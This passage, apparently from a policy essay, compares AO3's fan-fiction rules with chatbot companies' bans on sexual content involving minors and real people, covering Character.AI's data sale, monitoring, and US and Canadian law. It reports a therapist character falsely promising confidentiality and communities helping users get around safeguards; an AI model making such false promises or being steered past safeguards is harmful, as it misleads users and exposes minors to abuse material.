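Users had reason to think their conversations were private. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when two consumer groups tested Character.AI, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the tester shared would stay "just between you and me". The character could not keep that promise, because the company stores every exchange on its servers, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* points out.

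Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it can establish how the company obtained its data and whether anyone should be allowed to buy it. During a pause, the business could lose value and users could lose the service. Character.AI's argument about continuity deserves some weight, given how Replika's users reacted to a much smaller change. But continuity matters only to people who want to come back. The buyer could ask each adult at the next login whether to keep or delete their old chats, and delete the chats of anyone who doesn't return within, say, six months.

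Removing names would not make the chats safe to publish. WildChat used software to strip personal details from conversations before publishing them, but later researchers still found sensitive information that the software missed. A person who has talked to a companion chatbot for a year may be identifiable from a job, a town and an illness, even if no message contains a name.

An archive has much less to sell than a company that runs a private chat. Anyone who somehow acquired AO3 would mostly get stories that are already public, along with email addresses and some private records such as unpublished drafts.

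### What a company's money can buy

The main argument in favour of companies is that they can pay for monitoring that volunteers could never do. A company can run a classifier on every reply and hire people to review difficult cases and respond at any hour. It can also read private chats, so the user is not necessarily their only reader.

Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that earlier in 2026 Character.AI announced stronger oversight of conversations and more help for users who mentioned suicide or self-harm. The company had already ended open-ended chats for minors, and it called its measures more conservative than those of its peers. The risk scores in its files are further evidence of monitoring. AO3 has nothing similar, and its volunteers may never learn that a reader is in distress over a story.

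But a company that is running out of cash may cut monitoring just when it most needs to keep paying users happy. A new owner may also drop it. In October, the states warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a future purchaser could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The makers of smaller apps may never have been able to afford monitoring.

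The company also decides what its software looks for and whether to share the results. If a filter fails in 2% of conversations, the company may be the only one that knows, and publishing the figure could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. When a work on AO3 is mislabeled, any reader can find the mistake and point it out.

A regulator could require companies to publish their failure rates and let outside auditors check them. The software can check each reply and count those that break the user's limit without storing the text, so this would not require a permanent archive of sexual conversations. Auditors could run their own test conversations from adult accounts and compare the results with the published rate. Companies could also ask users to donate real chats for review, as the WildChat team did, and delete the rest on a schedule each user chooses.

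## Sexual content that no setting allows

Chatbot companies prohibit some sexual content regardless of a user's age or content setting. AO3 also has absolute limits, but few apply to written fiction. It accepts any fictional fanwork that is legal to post in the United States, while the main chatbot developers prohibit some legal stories. AO3 and the developers differ most over fictional characters under 18 and over real people.

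### Fictional minors

AO3 permits stories and drawings depicting sexual activity involving characters under 18, as long as the author applies the Underage Sex warning or formally declines to warn. It prohibits sexually explicit or suggestive photographic and photorealistic images of real children. It bans users who post or link to such images and reports those users to the authorities.

The image rule also covers pictures of adults. If a story appears to contain underage sexual content, AO3's volunteers may require the author to remove every photorealistic image of a person from it, including AI-generated ones. AO3 accepts that many such images have nothing to do with abuse, but it wanted a rule that volunteers could apply without subjective judgement.

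The volunteers are more lenient about a character's age in the text. According to AO3 (2025), they assume that a character is 18 or older unless something in the story indicates otherwise, even if the character is younger in the original work. A wrong decision affects only the label, because AO3 doesn't delete works for missing warnings.

Chatbot developers forbid the content itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, made sexual content involving minors the only category that the models must never produce, "whether fictional or real". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit sexualising anyone under 18 and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) confirmed that fictional stories of this kind count as violations and that the company bans accounts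 that try to obtain them.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", and defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of local law. Anthropic also prohibits all erotic chats, so its rule on minors forbids little sexual fiction that would otherwise be allowed. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* applies the ban on sexualising minors to companies that build products on its models, so a companion app that runs on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, cannot offer a setting that lifts it.

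Under an absolute ban, a character's age determines whether a sexual scene may exist at all, so AO3's presumption of adulthood would be a poor fit. If a character's description gives her age as 19 but everything else in it describes a much younger schoolgirl, the stated age should not settle the matter. If there is real doubt, the company should keep sexual content out of that character's conversations, since an adult user can easily choose another character. The company also has to keep track of a character's age as the story develops, because a flashback can make an adult character 15 again.

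The user's own age matters too, because people often play themselves in a chat, unlike readers of a story. If an age gate wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, a sexual scene between that user and a 30-year-old character involves a minor, even though the character's description breaks no rule.

### Written fiction in American and Canadian law

AO3 describes fiction about child sexual abuse as "generally legal" in the United States. American law treats images of real children differently from invented stories. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children even when the images are not obscene, mainly because making them abuses a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors. The next year, Congress passed a narrower law that covers obscene drawings and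 other pictures, but not text.

Written fiction is therefore legal unless it is obscene. The obscenity test has the same three parts as Texas's "harmful to minors" standard, but with adults in mind. Text alone can meet it, though prosecutions are rare. In 2008, a Pennsylvania woman pleaded guilty to federal obscenity charges over text-only stories on her website. AO3's "generally" is thus an important qualifier, and a warning does not make an obscene story lawful.

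Canada is stricter. Its Criminal Code makes it a crime to possess written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18, even if every character is invented. The law allows a defence for work that has a legitimate purpose, such as art or education, and does not pose an undue risk of harm to minors. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada also made an exception for written material that people create alone and keep for their own private use.

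Even with these exceptions, prosecutors have used the law against serious fiction. In Quebec, they charged the novelist Yvan Godbout over a horror novel that included the abuse of a child. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and held that parts of the law were unconstitutional, but courts in other provinces do not have to follow that decision.

A story that is legal to post in New York could be illegal to possess in Toronto. AO3 tells readers in stricter countries to observe the ratings and warnings and avoid works that may be illegal for them. The Underage Sex warning helps readers obey the law as well as avoid what they dislike, but it is an imperfect guide because authors can decline to warn.

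A chatbot company would find it harder to leave compliance to its users, because its own system writes the replies. The Canadian exception for private writing probably would not help either, since the user did not write the text alone and the company usually keeps a copy. A company operating in many countries has a practical reason to adopt one strict rule everywhere.

### Labels that help people find forbidden material

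A rule against sexualised minor characters does not keep them off platforms where users create the characters. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a study for Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, examined three kinds of harmful character and the communities that build them. The three kinds were sexualised minors, characters that promote eating disorders or self-harm, and violent extremists.

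CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* reports that Graphika's researchers found at least 10,000 chatbots openly advertised as sexualised characters who appeared to be minors. Graphika describes the figure more broadly, as more than 10,000 chatbots "identified as sexualized minors or engaging in harmful role-play", so the number of sexualised minors may be somewhat lower than CyberScoop's wording suggests. The figure leaves out private characters and any whose creators disguised them.

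Users needed no technical skill to publish a character, and people in online communities helped one another get around safeguards. Some of the chatbots ran on freely available models that anyone can retrain without the developer's oversight. Others used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those companies' bans had evidently failed in these cases. The findings date from March 2025 and may not describe current safeguards.

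The word "advertised" is important because labels such as AO3's warnings and tags help some people avoid content and others find it. AO3 accepts this because it permits the stories and would rather have them labelled than hidden among the rest. If a platform forbids the content, no user has a legitimate reason to search for it, so the platform should not offer a warning for it and should remove characters advertised as providing it.

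Labels help moderators, who can search for the same words as users. But once a company starts removing characters by label, creators have a reason to switch to coded terms, just as accurate ratings became a risk for authors when FanFiction.Net deleted explicit stories. A ban on certain words would catch careless creators first, so the company also has to check descriptions, pictures and what the characters say.

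Daniel Siegel, one of the Graphika researchers, told CyberScoop that many of the companies were small start-ups, and that their moderation and their incentive to moderate varied widely. He thought the problem on sites where users make characters from templates was more likely due to a lack of resources and experience than to malice. Model developers therefore have a reason to enforce their own bans rather than rely on every small customer to do it.

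### Real people

Real-person fiction is fan fiction about celebrities and other real people. AO3 holds that creating it "never constitutes harassment in and of itself", even if the story is sexual or the person would hate it. Deliberately bringing the story to that person's attention may be harassment, for example by dedicating it to them through AO3's gift feature. AO3 also prohibits impersonation, but it allows stories written in a celebrity's voice if they are clearly marked as fiction.

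Developers' rules on real people are less clear than their rules on minors. OpenAI prohibits "non-consensual intimate content" and using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The second rule probably does not cover a written chat with a character labelled as an imitation of a singer, because no one is likely to mistake it for the singer. The first rule might, but OpenAI does not define the phrase in the policy or specify whether it includes text that only the user sees.

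Anthropic prohibits intimate imagery made without the subject's consent. Its ban on impersonation exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", much as AO3's does, but a sexual chat with an imitation of a real person still breaks Anthropic's general ban on erotica. A companion company that allows erotica therefore needs its own rule on real people.

Character.AI tried restricting characters based on real people by the user's age before it ended open-ended chats for minors. Dupré reports in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that the company appeared to have blocked users under 18 from some of its most popular characters, including imitations of Elon Musk and Selena Gomez. That might protect young users, but it does nothing for the person being imitated, whose interest in the matter is the same whatever the user's age.

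A private sexual chat about a real person may harm that person less than a public story would, because no one else sees it unless the user shares it. But the person also cannot discover it or object to it. If a chatbot character based on the person is public, thousands of people may use it, and the company may earn money from someone who never agreed to it. Imitating the person's voice or face would increase the harm.

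### Testing AO3's line

AO3 argues that harm to a fictional character is not harm to a person, and that bans on upsetting subjects also remove valuable work. It points out that moderators have often treated a romance between two women as more sexual than the same romance between a man and a woman. Macy cites Wattpad, which removed LGBT stories based on the *Warrior Cats* books after parents complained.

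Allowing only stories that condemn abuse would not solve this problem. Macy compares such demands from fans to the Hays Code, Hollywood's self-censorship rules from the 1930s to the 1960s, which required films to show wrongdoing being punished. A survivor's story may be ambiguous or unresolved, and a volunteer would have to decide whether it condemned the abuse strongly enough.

The main factual objection is that fiction may affect how readers behave. Macy accepts that repeated exposure to some content can normalise attitudes, particularly among younger audiences. CyberScoop states that virtual abuse material can lead to escalating behaviour, but does not name the research. Even if that is true of images or interactive chatbots, it may not be true of written stories.

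A story about an identifiable private person is a harder case for AO3. Suppose a man posts an explicit story about a former girlfriend, uses her full name and city, and labels it as real-person fiction. He doesn't send it to her, but her colleagues find it. Under AO3's rules on personal information, a full name, city or birth date in real-person fiction does not ordinarily count as personal data, even if the person is not a public figure. The volunteers could decide from the context that he was harassing her, but the story alone would not be enough.

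The argument that fiction harms no actual person fails here because the woman is real. It is even weaker when the subject is a real teenager, yet AO3's policy appears to allow written sexual stories about real teenagers too. AO3 could prohibit sexual stories about real minors and private individuals without affecting survivors who write about invented characters. Survivors who write about their own abuse might need an exception, although AO3 already excludes primarily autobiographical essays.

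### Testing the chatbots' line

The argument for a stricter rule in chatbots does not depend on showing that written fiction causes abuse. A company that forbids a scene is refusing to have its own system write it, which is a smaller step than deleting someone else's story. Chatbot users also take part in the scene. If such scenes risk reinforcing a sexual interest in children, a chatbot that adapts to its user seems more likely to do so than a finished story.

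The survivors whom AO3 wants to protect are also a hard case for the chatbot rule. Suppose a woman of 35 is writing about abuse she suffered at 14 and asks a chatbot to edit a chapter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* allowed non-graphic references to abuse in personal accounts, with the model keeping to a factual tone. But its ban also covered changes to text supplied by the user, so the model would have to refuse to edit a graphic passage that the woman had written herself. The argument that the company's system produces the text is much weaker in this case.

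A survivor whose chapter falls under the ban can still write and publish it without the chatbot, so she loses only its help with editing. That seems acceptable, since an exception for survivors would let other people evade the rule by claiming to be survivors. It would be much less acceptable if she lost her account or was reported to the authorities for asking for help.

Mistakes of this kind could be common because real violations are probably a small share of all conversations. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rule, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 1,000:

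share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

A company can reasonably block a reply based on such a flag, because a mistaken block does limited harm, but a person should review the case before the company bans or reports anyone. OpenAI says its experts review possible abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, and that it reports banned accounts when apparent child sexual abuse material is involved. A stranger would still read a survivor's chapter, so the company should warn users about human review before they share such writing.

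The ban is also harder to test than an ordinary content setting. OpenAI points out that American law prohibits creating child sexual abuse material even to test a model's safeguards, and it has supported legislation in New York that would protect responsible testing. This legal restriction matters most for images. For text, a company could measure how often the model refuses and stop each test as soon as a reply begins to break the rule.

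A ban on sexual roleplay with real people would also need an exception for historical figures. A romance with Henry VIII involves a real person, but there is nobody alive whose consent the company could ask for. The ban could cover living people and those who died recently, while the ordinary content setting applied to people who died long ago.
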